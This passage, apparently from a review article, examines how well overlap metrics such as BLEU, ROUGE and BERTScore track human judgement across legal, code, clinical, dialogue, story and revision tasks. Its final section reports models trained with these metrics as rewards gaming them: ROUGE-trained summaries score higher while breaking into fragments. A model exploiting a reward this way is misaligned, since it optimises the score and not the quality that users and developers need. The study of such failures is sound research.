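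Several detectors respond to length, and ROUGE-L marks long answers as false, so they agree for a reason unrelated to truth. When the researchers repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds no new false statement, AUROC with ROUGE-L labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964. On Llama's answers to the same question set, however, perplexity scored nearly the same with ROUGE-L labels (0.709) as with the judge's (0.700). Giving Mistral five example answers in the prompt narrowed the gap between scores under the two sets of labels for four of five detectors, probably because its answers then looked more like the references.

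Much of the error comes from applying one fixed cut-off to answers of every length. When the researchers compared the metrics without a cut-off, ROUGE separated the answers the judge accepted from those it rejected better than BLEU or BERTScore did. On Llama's answers, ROUGE's AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.62 for BLEU and 0.77 for BERTScore. ROUGE is thus quite informative about whether a short answer is right.

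### Legal reasoning

Overlap metrics did well on German law exams, where answers run to many hundreds of words, so length alone does not determine the result. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested language models and people on such exams. The student must name the rule to be checked, define its elements, apply each one to the facts and state the result. A good solution therefore shares statute citations, definitions and stock phrases with the expert's reference solution.

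The human evaluation covered 45 solutions to 15 cases. For each case, one solution came from a person working without AI, one from a person using it and one from a language model. Three graders marked every solution out of 100 without knowing who or what had written it. The Pearson correlation with their average mark was 0.70 for BLEU, 0.68 for ROUGE, 0.72 for METEOR and 0.76 for an LLM judge, GPT-5.4 mini.

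With 45 solutions, the 95% confidence interval around BLEU's correlation of 0.70 runs from about 0.51 to 0.82, and the true uncertainty is larger because the solutions share 15 cases. The graders also disagreed substantially, with the highest and lowest marks for a solution 23.9 points apart on average. But BLEU's correlation was also 0.70 within the human solutions and within the machine solutions, so the overall result does not come merely from separating the two groups.

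An embedding metric that represents each whole text as one vector had a correlation of only 0.32. One vector mainly captures the topic, which all solutions to a case share. MoverScore, which also uses embeddings but matches individual words, reached 0.85 on the same solutions, so the low correlation is not common to all embedding metrics. Both figures are based on just 22 solutions, and the interval around 0.32 runs from −0.12 to 0.65.

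Length explains part of the success of the overlap metrics. A longer solution can earn marks for covering more issues, and it has more chances to match the reference. When Nagl and colleagues controlled for length, the correlations weakened but did not disappear.

They also compared the metrics with the LLM judge on far more solutions.

| Material | Solutions | BLEU | ROUGE | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
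| New exam cases, language models | 180 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| New exam cases, people without AI | 65 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| New exam cases, people with AI | 155 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Published exam cases, language models | 6,959 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Short legal questions, language models | 6,365 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

BLEU's correlations on human solutions are about half those on the 45 marked solutions, so 0.70 may be optimistic. But the judge is imperfect, and it gave less credit for overlap than the human graders did.

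The short questions gave the worst results. Each requires a yes or no with a brief explanation, and the models' most common error was getting the yes or no wrong. An answer can repeat all the right legal terms and still give "yes" where the correct answer is "no", which is the same problem as the missing "not" in the medicine example.

Legal meaning can also depend on a single noun. *JUDGEBERT*, by Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025), gives the example of "automobile" and "vehicle", which are near-synonyms in ordinary language. In Quebec law, a bicycle is a vehicle but not an automobile, so swapping the words can change what an insurance policy covers. An embedding metric is designed to treat such words as similar.

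In one study, GPT-4 Turbo simplified 297 passages from French-language insurance forms, and five law students rated from 1 to 10 how well each version preserved the legal meaning. On the roughly 90 pairs kept for testing, BERTScore's correlation with the average rating was 0.46, while the other existing metrics' correlations were between −0.05 and 0.38. When converted to the same ten-point scale, BERTScore was higher than the human rating in 82% of cases. Overrating is more dangerous than underrating here because it would let a misleading simplification through.

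These results are weak evidence against BERTScore in general. The students hardly agreed (Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement, was 0.10), and BERTScore ran on an English language model. The metrics also compared each simplification with the original passage instead of an expert's simplification, so the results don't measure how much a good reference would help. Beauchemin and colleagues did not correlate BLEU or ROUGE with the ratings.

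### Computer code

Overlap metrics can misjudge code, even though programming languages have a strict syntax and few keywords. Programs with little text in common can do the same thing, and one wrong symbol can stop a program from working. Evtikhiev, Sokolov and colleagues (2022), in *Out of the BLEU*, give the example of a request to join a list of three strings. One model instead produced code that makes a set from the wrong strings. Its BLEU score was still 48 out of 100, because it shared most of its brackets, quotation marks and commas with the reference.

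They tested six metrics on two collections of Python code. The first contains mostly single lines from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Twelve developers graded the output of five models on it from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, and each snippet received 4.5 grades on average. The second describes cards from the game Hearthstone, and four people graded the output of two models on it.

So few models allow hardly any comparisons, so Evtikhiev and colleagues created artificial models by replacing part of one model's output with better or worse snippets from the others. On the Stack Overflow code, no metric could reliably identify the better model if the scores differed by less than 5 points out of 100. On the Hearthstone code, where nearly every program has the same outline, a difference of 2 points was enough. ChrF and ROUGE-L did best overall, and BLEU, the usual choice at the time, did worse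 than chrF. Real models differ from each other more than these artificial ones do, so the thresholds may not apply to them.

Researchers now usually evaluate generated code by running it against tests. Any program that gives the right result passes, whatever its variable names or structure, so no reference program is needed. HumanEval, a 2021 set of Python tasks with tests, was an early example. In 2022, Evtikhiev and colleagues expected overlap metrics to remain useful because tests take a lot of work to write and give no partial credit. In one of their examples, two attempts to remove empty values from a dictionary both fail, but a developer would much prefer the first, which has the right idea and a stray bracket, to the second, which only lists the values.

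### Clinical reports

A medical report can't be tested by running it like a program, so researchers still compare reports with references. In *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026), radiologists recorded the omissions and incorrect statements in reports on cone-beam CT scans, a type of three-dimensional X-ray. Reports with higher BLEU and ROUGE-L scores tended to have fewer omissions, with Spearman correlations between −0.45 and −0.48. The correlations were weaker for incorrect statements (−0.32 to −0.36) and for the radiologists' order of preference (−0.34 to −0.39).

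This difference is expected from the formulas, since omitting a finding removes many matching words, while writing "left" for "right" removes only one. The researchers consider the metrics useful for checking completeness and overall preference on a large scale, but leave questions of safety and correctness to experts.

*Reinventing Clinical Dialogue* (2025), a survey of medical dialogue systems, notes that BLEU and ROUGE penalise harmless paraphrases in clinical text too. For radiology, it describes RadGraph F1, which extracts the clinical findings and their relations from the generated report and the reference, then compares those instead of the words. RadGraph F1 still needs a good reference, but the two texts don't have to use the same wording.

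### Which answers are compared, and who grades them

Some of the spread in these results comes from the choice of test items. In an extreme case, Beauchemin and colleagues added pairs of identical sentences, which deserve the top score, and pairs of unrelated sentences, which deserve the bottom one. This raised BERTScore's correlation from 0.46 to 0.94, though the metric was no better at scoring real simplifications.

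The averages published in *BALSAM* show the same effect with real models. Across the 21 models with complete scores outside translation, average ROUGE and average human rating have a Pearson correlation of about 0.55. Two models, DBRX and Mistral Large, did far worse than the rest on both measures. Without them the correlation is about −0.25, so ROUGE separated the two failures from the rest but did not help in choosing among the other 19. The ROUGE averages cover the whole benchmark and the human ratings only a sample, which adds some noise.

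Showing graders the reference can also make their scores agree more with the metric's. This probably does little harm in *CUS-QA*, because a cave, for example, has only one name, and a reference that doesn't give it is wrong. A legal solution, however, can reach a defensible result through different reasoning from the reference. The graders in *BenGER* used a marking scheme based on the reference solution, and Nagl and colleagues acknowledge that some correlation between grades and overlap with the reference should therefore be expected.

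How much of the 0.70 this accounts for is unknown. A second group of lawyers could mark the same 45 solutions without seeing the reference. If BLEU's correlation with their marks were much lower, part of the original agreement would reflect the first group's preference for answers that resembled one expert's solution. If it stayed near 0.70, that would be strong evidence that good legal answers tend to use the same words.

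## Correlation studies of open-ended text

Two good solutions to a law exam cite many of the same statutes, but two good replies to "what do you want to do tonight?" may have no words in common. The usual argument against reference-based metrics for open-ended text builds on this difference:

1. An open-ended request has many good answers.
2. Those answers share little wording.
3. A set of references contains only one or a few of them.
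4. A candidate's distance from the references therefore says little about its quality.

The conclusion is a matter of degree, because a metric is still useful if good answers are on average somewhat closer to the references than bad ones. A simple model shows how much depends on the number of good answers. Suppose good answers come in k equally common wordings, a good candidate matches a reference only if both use the same wording, and a bad candidate never matches. With m references picked at random, the chance that a good candidate has a match is

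c = 1 − (1 − 1/k)^m

If the good answer matches no reference, the metric's choice between a good and a bad answer is random. Its agreement rate on such pairs is therefore 1/2 + c/2, where c is the chance that the good answer matches a reference. With k equally likely good answers, c depends on k and on the number of references. If k is 2, one reference gives 75% agreement and five give 98%. If k is 20, one gives 52.5%, five give 61%, and twenty give only 82%. The task is harder for real metrics because bad answers often match a reference too.

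Extra references thus weaken the step about the small sample, but only slightly when k is large. Improving a single reference doesn't change k, but it may still help if the better reference happens to use one of the more common wordings, or if the reference and the candidates share the style of language models.

Good answers share little wording even when experts write about the same subject. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) compared human peer reviews of the same scientific papers and found an average BERTScore of only about 12 to 18 out of 100. These scores are presumably rescaled so that unrelated sentences score about 0.

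### Conversation

Researchers first made this argument in detail about chatbots. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which one speaker suggests seeing a movie. The reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A model's reply, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!", is just as reasonable but has a BLEU score of 0.

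"How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System" (Liu et al., 2016) tested the metrics on 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a forum for technical help with Ubuntu, with five possible replies to each. Volunteers rated every reply from 1 to 5. On Twitter, the Spearman correlation with the average rating was 0.12 for ROUGE, 0.19 for METEOR and 0.36 for BLEU computed on single words and word pairs. On Ubuntu, no metric had a significant correlation. When the researchers randomly split the volunteers into two groups, the groups' ratings had a correlation of about 0.95, so noisy ratings don't explain the metrics' weak correlations.

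The test should have been fairly easy for the metrics, because the replies ranged from ones picked at random from other conversations to ones people wrote for the study. Even BLEU's correlation of 0.36 depended partly on punctuation and very common words, which carry little meaning, and it fell to 0.20 when Liu and colleagues removed them. With only 100 replies per source, though, the study could easily have missed a true correlation of up to about 0.2 on Ubuntu.

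The Ubuntu result may seem odd, since technical help often requires particular terms. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models of the time rarely produced those terms, and a metric can't give a higher score for the right command if no candidate contains it.

In *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019) tested whether more references would improve metrics' agreement with human ratings. They had online workers write four further replies to each of 6,740 turns in a set of everyday conversations. They then scored 500 replies, five to each of 100 turns, comparing each with its closest reference. The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings. Greedy matching is an older embedding metric that matches words much as BERTScore does.

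| Metric | One reference | Five references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| METEOR | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Greedy matching | 0.13 | 0.24 |

The improvement came from the number of references, not their quality. Raters found 92% of a sample of the new references appropriate, compared with 95% of the originals. In one example, a customer asks for the check and the model replies "sure, i'll grab it and be right with you". This reply has a BLEU score of 0.03 against the original reference, "ok, how was everything?", and 0.33 against all five references, which include the new "i'll be right back with it".

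The correlations levelled off at four to eight references, which Gupta and colleagues take as a sign that these cover the possible replies well enough. But the correlations were still below 0.3 for nearly every metric. The levelling-off could also mean that so many good replies remain uncovered that a few more references hardly make a difference. Gupta and colleagues note that the number needed depends on the turn, since "Would you like to dance?" has fewer likely replies than "What did you do yesterday?"

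Scoring against a single reference also produced a wrong ranking. Human replies had a BLEU score (counting single words and word pairs) of 0.051, lower than three of the four models. With several references, human replies scored 0.164 and the best model scored 0.106. However, one model still scored slightly higher than the human replies on two of the embedding metrics.

If the reference is drawn at random from the good answers, a candidate's expected score is its average similarity to all of them, so the metric rewards the most typical answer. A bland reply such as "I don't know" can outscore an interesting one because its common words appear in many references, while the interesting reply resembles few of them.

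### Long explanations

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, tested ROUGE-L on ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Overlap metrics might do better on these answers than on small talk, because an explanation of how a jellyfish lives without a brain, for example, has to contain certain facts. They had built a system with the highest ROUGE-L score on the public leaderboard, then checked whether such a score meant that the answers were good. The table compares this system with two earlier ones, RAG and BART + DPR, and with texts that don't answer the question at all.

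| Text scored | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG | 16.1 |
| Human answer to a different question, picked at random | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 |
| The question itself, repeated five times | 20.0 |
| Longest human answer, scored against the others | 21.2 |
| The new system | 24.4 |

Repeating the question scored higher than two real systems, although on a separate test set it beat only RAG. The new system scored higher than the human answers, but in direct comparisons people chose the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%.

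Too few references or poor reference quality can't easily explain this failure. Each question had an average of about 12 human answers, the score came from the closest one, and people clearly preferred the human answers to the system's. But the human answers weren't independent. Krishna and colleagues note that Reddit users can read earlier answers and may deliberately add something different, so answers written separately might overlap more.

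Krishna and colleagues' raters were mostly computer science students, who often didn't know the subject. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues therefore hired experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history. They also tested the metrics on older ratings from Krishna and colleagues and from the work on WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions using web pages. The table gives agreement rates in per cent for the metrics and for a rule that always picks the longer answer.

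| Comparison | Pairs | ROUGE | BERTScore | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' choices | 129 | 58 | 57 | 68 |
| WebGPT, human against model | 637 | 53 | 57 | 52 |
| WebGPT, model against model | 1,923 | 53 | 51 | 57 |
| Krishna, human against model | 419 | 43 | 46 | 61 |
| Krishna, model against model | 370 | 52 | 61 | 48 |

The experts agreed with each other 80% of the time. The metrics could be tested against the experts' choices on only 109 pairs, because the history questions had no spare answer to use as a reference. The margin of error for these results is therefore about 9 points. The WebGPT comparison of models is large enough to give precise results, and ROUGE did only slightly better than chance on it.

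The experts' explanations suggest why. The experts most often mentioned factual accuracy, and they mentioned completeness twice as often as WebGPT's non-expert raters did. For example, one expert rejected an explanation of baldness because it gave only one theory, which might not be entirely right. An incomplete answer like this can have the same vocabulary as a complete one.

The references in these studies were ordinary forum answers. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2024) used better references, taken from exam solutions in Chinese and top-ranked Reddit answers in English. Two experts checked each reference and discarded it if either found it invalid. On 7,323 pairs of answers, ROUGE agreed with the annotators 55.5% of the time in English and 49.7% in Chinese, while BERTScore agreed 54.1% of the time in English and 52.4% in Chinese. Human agreement was between 73% and 80%.

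This is strong evidence that the problem lies in the wording and not only in the choice of reference. The annotators had instructions to list the key information in the reference and choose the answer that contained more of it. They therefore judged answers largely by how closely the content matched the reference, and ROUGE still missed most of this similarity.

The metrics look worse here than they might on an ordinary sample because Fan and colleagues both chose answers of similar quality and allowed ties, which a metric with three decimal places almost never predicts. GPT-4o, an LLM judge that also saw the reference, did only moderately better, at 61.7% in English and 53.2% in Chinese.

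*An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of open and closed questions. Raters judged seven language models' answers to three sets of questions. WikiEval has factual questions based on Wikipedia. ASQA has ambiguous factual questions, so a full answer must address each interpretation. ANTIQUE has open questions from Yahoo! Answers, such as requests for reasons, instructions or experiences. The figures are Spearman correlations with the human ratings.

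| Metric | WikiEval | ASQA | ANTIQUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.11 | −0.08 |
| BERTScore | 0.56 | 0.16 | −0.24 |
| GPT-4o as judge, detailed instructions | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

ROUGE-L did at least as well as the LLM judge on closed questions, but its scores did not track human judgement on open ones. The negative correlations probably come from pooling the answers of all seven models, because the correlations calculated separately for each model average 0.06 for ROUGE-L and 0.02 for BERTScore. Both metrics gave lower scores to longer answers, so pooling would push the correlation below zero if the better models also wrote longer answers.

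The sources of the references also differ, so openness may not be the only cause. A forum answer from Yahoo! is likely to be a worse reference than one based on Wikipedia, and Xian and colleagues did not replace it with a better one. The ASQA result also shows that factual content isn't enough. A much cruder check on ASQA, which tested whether the answer contained the expected short answers, had a correlation of 0.41. So for a long answer with a few required facts, a list of those facts can be a better reference than a well-written paragraph.

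### Stories

Stories have even fewer facts that they must include. *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) compared 72 automatic metrics, including BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR, chrF and BERTScore, with human ratings of 1,056 stories for relevance, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity. Each of the 96 prompts had ten machine stories and one human story, which served as the reference.

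One prompt describes an afterlife in which a pest exterminator must fight every animal he killed. In the human story, he has fought raccoons and skunks for 3,000 years. One machine story is about who gets to be an exterminator, and the other is about an unconscious young man called hell. Raters gave the story about the young man a higher average score (about 3.2 out of 5, against 2.2), and its ROUGE-1 score was also higher (0.33 against 0.24). BLEU was practically zero for both machine stories.

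The metrics did less well over the whole collection. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) summarises their correlations with human ratings as weak for single stories and better for whole systems, with chrF among the better metrics. The systems were GPT-2 and others of its time or earlier, and their stories often made little sense, so the system-level result may not hold for current models.

The weak correlations are also partly due to the human ratings themselves. Agreement among raters was only fair to moderate overall. For example, the three raters of the exterminator story gave it 1, 3 and 4 for complexity. The six qualities they rated vary fairly independently. The Kendall correlation between relevance and surprise was only 0.16, so no single similarity score could track both well.

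The closest evidence for current models is indirect, because it compares BERTScore with an LLM judge rather than with human readers. *What Comes Next?* (2026) used both to score story continuations from 32 system configurations, and their rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.70. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because the judge's criteria included consistency with the reference. BERTScore's range was also very narrow, from 8.0 to 9.1 on a ten-point scale, while the judge's ran from 3.3 to 9.4.

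Measures that don't use a reference can also agree poorly with human judgement. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested measures of creativity and found none that correlated strongly with human ratings of stories. For stories by language models, only one measure had a correlation with an absolute value above 0.2, and it was negative. LLM judges can also use references poorly. In *CLIN* (2026), judges compared short Persian literary texts with a reference. The results depended heavily on which reference they saw, and no single reference helped consistently.

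### Revised text

A revised sentence usually shares most of its words with the original, so overlap metrics seem suited to evaluating revisions, and researchers use them for this. *CASIMIR* (2024), for example, uses BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore to compare a model's revision of a scientific sentence with the authors' own revision.

When the task is to revise a sentence, ROUGE-1 can score an unchanged copy above a real improvement, because the original shares most of its words with the reference. Suppose a sentence has 20 words and the author improves it by replacing three. A model that changes nothing still shares 17 words with the author's version and scores 0.85. Another model that fixes the same fault with three different words and improves two others shares only 15 and scores 0.75.

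In *Identifying Reliable Evaluation Metrics for Scientific Text Revision*, Jourdan, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) had people assess revisions and also found that ROUGE and BERTScore mainly capture similarity, not meaningful improvement. LLM judges could tell whether a revision followed the instructions but had trouble judging whether it was correct. Combining LLM judges with metrics designed for the task was the most reliable approach. In January 2026, Jourdan and colleagues corrected some of their agreement figures but kept these conclusions.

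One partial remedy is SARI, a metric that compares the revision with both the original and the reference. *CASIMIR* reports it alongside the other metrics. SARI can distinguish a change from no change, but its measure of whether the change was good still depends on one author's choice of words.

### High agreement on general chat prompts

Chang and colleagues found that BLEU with five model-written references agreed with chatbot users 74.2% of the time. This seems to contradict the findings above, but many requests in general chat are hardly open-ended, such as those for a fact or a set format, and sometimes one of the two answers is plainly bad.

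These cases could account for most of the agreement. Suppose BLEU were right on 85% of such pairs and on 55% of the rest, which is roughly the rate its rivals reach on long explanations. An overall rate of 74.2% would then require 64% of the pairs to be easier ones, a plausible share for questions put to chatbots in 2023. The actual share is unknown because Chang and colleagues sorted their prompts by subject, not by how open-ended they were.

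Their subjects include writing, where BLEU came especially close to the reward models. This may not show that the agreement extends to open-ended text, because "writing" can mean a business letter as well as a story. Coming close to a reward model also doesn't make BLEU accurate, since reward models can be inaccurate themselves. Fan and colleagues tested the same two reward models on their English explanations and found that they agreed with the annotators 54.4% and 56.0% of the time. ROUGE did about as well, at 55.5%, but all three did poorly.

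Lyu and colleagues' results by task suggest that ROUGE falls further short of human agreement on more open-ended tasks. If random choice does equally well on every task, ROUGE with human-written references covered over 90% of the gap between random choice and another person on fact checking and on questions about a given text, compared with 54% on free writing and 29% on brainstorming. Open questions are an exception at about 81%, but only because people agreed with each other so little on them. Each figure is based on few pairs, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

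Chang and colleagues' data would allow a better test with little extra work. Each prompt in the comparison with users already has references from nine models, so the BLEU scores of these references against each other would measure how open the prompt is, at least for language models. One could then compute BLEU's agreement with users separately for prompts with high and low overlap between references. If agreement stayed near 74% on the low-overlap prompts, the argument that BLEU works poorly when a prompt has many good answers would need serious revision.

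Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, have since collected human ratings of newer models on tasks in 30 languages, including open-ended generation. They conclude that the ratings show the limits of automatic evaluation, but this conclusion is not specific to overlap metrics.

### When the candidate is better than the reference

A copy of the reference gets the highest possible score, so no candidate can score above it, however good it is. Suppose quality were a single number and the metric measured only the distance from the reference:

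score = −|q − q_ref|

If a metric scores candidates by how close their quality is to the reference's, it can correctly rank candidates that are worse than the reference but not those that are better. With a reference of quality 6, candidates of quality 3 and 5 score −3 and −1, which is the right order. Candidates of quality 7 and 9 score −1 and −3, so the better candidate gets the lower score.

Excellent answers usually differ from a mediocre reference in wording that has nothing to do with their quality, so metric scores are more likely to have almost no correlation with human ratings than to reverse their order. Casola and colleagues found roughly this for summaries by four LLMs, three of which were rated above the human references for coherence and fluency. This also fits a 2019 study by Peyrard, cited by Oliva and colleagues, in which different versions of ROUGE disagreed with each other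 more on highly rated summaries.

In the study with expert judges, Xu and colleagues found that experts preferred GPT-3's long explanations to highly upvoted human answers 62% of the time. The figure was 90% in economics and law but only 24% in history, where the human answers were much longer. Most fields had about ten comparisons, so the differences between fields are rough estimates. The references came from the same forum as the human answers, so many of them were probably worse than the candidates.

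The problem is hardest to see when the reference is good but incomplete. *Beyond Imitation* scored automatic peer reviews by their similarity to human ones. Its own system scored relatively low on most of the metrics, and its reviews differed most from human reviews in what they focused on. A review would get a low score whether it found a real flaw that everyone else missed or complained about something irrelevant, so someone has to check the complaint against the paper to tell which it is.

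## Training a model with an overlap score as the reward

A developer can also train a model to write text that scores well on a metric. This is a harder test of the metric than a correlation study, where the writers of the scored texts usually paid no attention to it. Training adjusts the model to raise its scores, and any flaw in the metric becomes a way to raise them.

Suppose again that a score is true quality plus an independent random error, with standard deviations s and e. If both are normally distributed and someone picks the highest-scoring outputs, the share of their lead that reflects real quality is on average

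s² / (s² + e²)

When s equals e, half of the lead is real. Choosing among finished outputs therefore usually helps, even with a mediocre metric. So does choosing among a few design options, as Freitag and colleagues did with paraphrased references. Training is riskier because the model can drift towards kinds of text that no correlation study included, such as strings of likely words, and the error may be much larger on such text.

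In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a program computes a reward, and the training algorithm makes answers with high rewards more probable. Ordinary fine-tuning instead teaches the model to predict the reference word by word. Most recent experiments use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each prompt, the model writes several answers, and each answer i with reward rᵢ gets an "advantage":

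Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Answers with a positive advantage become more probable, and those with a negative advantage become less probable. If four answers have BLEU scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.20, their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Only comparisons between answers to the same prompt matter, so low BLEU scores overall do no harm. But if the differences were ten times smaller, the advantages would be the same, so GRPO can reinforce meaningless differences in score.

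### Higher scores and worse text

Google's engineers trained English–French models in the ordinary way and then refined them with a sentence-level BLEU reward (*Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, 2016). The BLEU score of eight combined models rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average human rating of 500 translations, on a scale from 0 to 6, went from 4.46 to 4.44. The engineers suggested that the sample or the BLEU gain might have been too small for a difference to show, or that BLEU did not match what people valued. They left the method out of their experiments on Google's own, much larger data.

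Training with a ROUGE reward made summaries visibly worse. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained three versions of a model on news articles: one learned only to predict the reference, one learned only from a ROUGE-L reward, and one combined the two. The versions were compared on 100 articles, and five people rated each summary from 1 to 10.

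| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the reference | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version with the highest ROUGE score was the least readable. One of its summaries, about a Formula One race, starts well and then breaks down into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." That summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the readable summary from the first version scored 41.58.

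Such fragments raise the score for the same reason that cutting a summary's ending can: a word needs only a low chance of matching to raise F1. At a score of 0.5, the chance must be above 25%, which it may well be for "in" or "and". A ROUGE-2 reward instead led to summaries that almost always ran to the maximum length, and many stopped in the middle of a sentence.

Training the model both to maximize the overlap score and to predict the reference solved the readability problem, because predicting the reference also teaches the model what normal sentences look like. *Answers Unite!* (2019) changed the reward instead. It suggests that using ROUGE as both the reward and the test amplifies ROUGE's faults, and reports that human raters found summaries more relevant when the reward was based on question answering.

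In translation, using a trained metric as the reward could improve the output while BLEU fell. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) compared BLEU with BLEURT, a trained metric, as rewards. With the BLEURT reward, the BLEU score for Japanese–English dropped from 28.81 to 20.75. Yet human raters compared models on three language pairs and found that the BLEURT-trained models left out less of the meaning. Fluency did not improve significantly, and the results for adequacy were uneven. The human evaluation had only 50 items for each pair of models, with three raters per item.

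The algorithms of the time were also inefficient. A model learns only from the outputs it samples, and *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) argues that translation models mostly sample words that already have a high probability, so they seldom find better ones. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), however, found that training could raise the probability of unlikely words, and confirmed that the choice of reward was important.

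### BLEU as a reward for chatbots

Chang and colleagues returned to the idea in 2025 with modern language models. They had found that BLEU agreed with chatbot users almost as often as reward models did, so they used it as the reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. All three were base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no official training in following instructions. Llama's responses to chat prompts were so poor that the researchers fine-tuned it before training it with BLEU.

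Chang and colleagues took 50,000 prompts, mostly related to writing, from Tülu 3, a public collection of instructions with answers. They had each base model answer these prompts and kept the 5,000 whose answers had the lowest BLEU scores. People had written 45% of the references in the larger pool, and language models such as ChatGPT had written the rest. In training, the model went through the prompts once and wrote eight answers to each.

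The table gives the average score out of 100 on four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. The reward model has 8 billion parameters. The last row is for the developer's own chat version of each model.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (for Llama, first fine-tuning only) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Fine-tuning on the references, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
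| Fine-tuning, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Official chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

The random rewards are an important control, because other researchers had found that even random rewards could improve Qwen models' mathematics. In this experiment, training with them raised the larger Qwen model's score by one point and made the smaller model worse. Training with BLEU as the reward raised the larger model's score by ten points, so the improvement came from the reward and not merely from the training procedure.

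One pass of fine-tuning takes far fewer training steps than GRPO with a BLEU reward. With the same number of steps, fine-tuning beat the BLEU reward by 1.2 points on the larger Qwen model and by 3.9 on the smaller one. On Llama, one pass of fine-tuning was already slightly better. Chang and colleagues point out that no comparison between such different methods is entirely fair. But anyone who has references for a BLEU reward can also fine-tune on them, and these results give little reason to expect better benchmark scores from the BLEU reward than from fine-tuning.

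Training with BLEU did have an advantage in factual accuracy. The researchers had the Qwen2.5-7B versions answer 400 questions from three collections. VeriScore, an automatic tool, split the answers into claims and checked each against web search results. The BLEU-trained model scored higher than both the fine-tuned model and the one trained with the reward model on two collections, and about the same as the reward-model version on the third. The VeriScore result also depends on how many supported claims an answer contains, but the tool does not check whether those claims answer the question.

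BLEU training did not seem to harm creative writing. On the creative tasks in one benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7 after training with BLEU, 67.2 with the reward model and 60.4 after one pass of fine-tuning. The untrained model scored 51.3. These scores also came from an LLM judge and do not measure how varied the answers were, so a model could score well with competent stories that all resembled one another.

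The only human check covered 120 pairs of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, one from the version trained with BLEU and one from the version trained with the reward model. Two of the paper's co-authors judged them without knowing which was which. One found the BLEU answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases and the other in 52.5%. Both figures include ties, so if the second judge declared a tie in more than 5% of cases, that judge preferred the reward-model version more often than the BLEU version. Where both judges had a preference, their agreement was only fair (Cohen's kappa 0.34). The test can rule out a collapse like the one in the ROUGE-trained summaries, but not a moderate difference in quality.

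### Which prompts and which references

The choice of prompts mattered as much as the choice of reward. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.3 after BLEU training on the prompts with the lowest initial BLEU, 40.7 after training on random prompts, and 33.4 after training on those with the highest initial BLEU. The last score is slightly below the untrained model's. On the prompts with the highest initial BLEU, the model's answers already resembled the references, so the remaining differences in BLEU may have come mostly from chance differences in wording, which GRPO would still have reinforced.

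Chang and colleagues also changed the references while keeping the hardest 1,000 prompts and the BLEU reward.

| References | Average score, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (people and language models) | 45.3 |
| Five references per prompt | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

Gemini was one of the strongest writers on the list, but its answers were almost useless as references. They averaged 670 tokens, compared with 300 for Claude's, while the model in training could write at most 512. BLEU's brevity penalty probably rewarded the model more for writing longer answers than for writing better ones. References from the small Llama model worked about as well as Claude's.

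Across the five single writers, the correlation between BLEU's agreement with users and the quality of the trained model was 0.34. Chang and colleagues call this moderately strong, but with only five data points it could easily be chance. A reference that is good for grading finished answers may therefore not be good for training.

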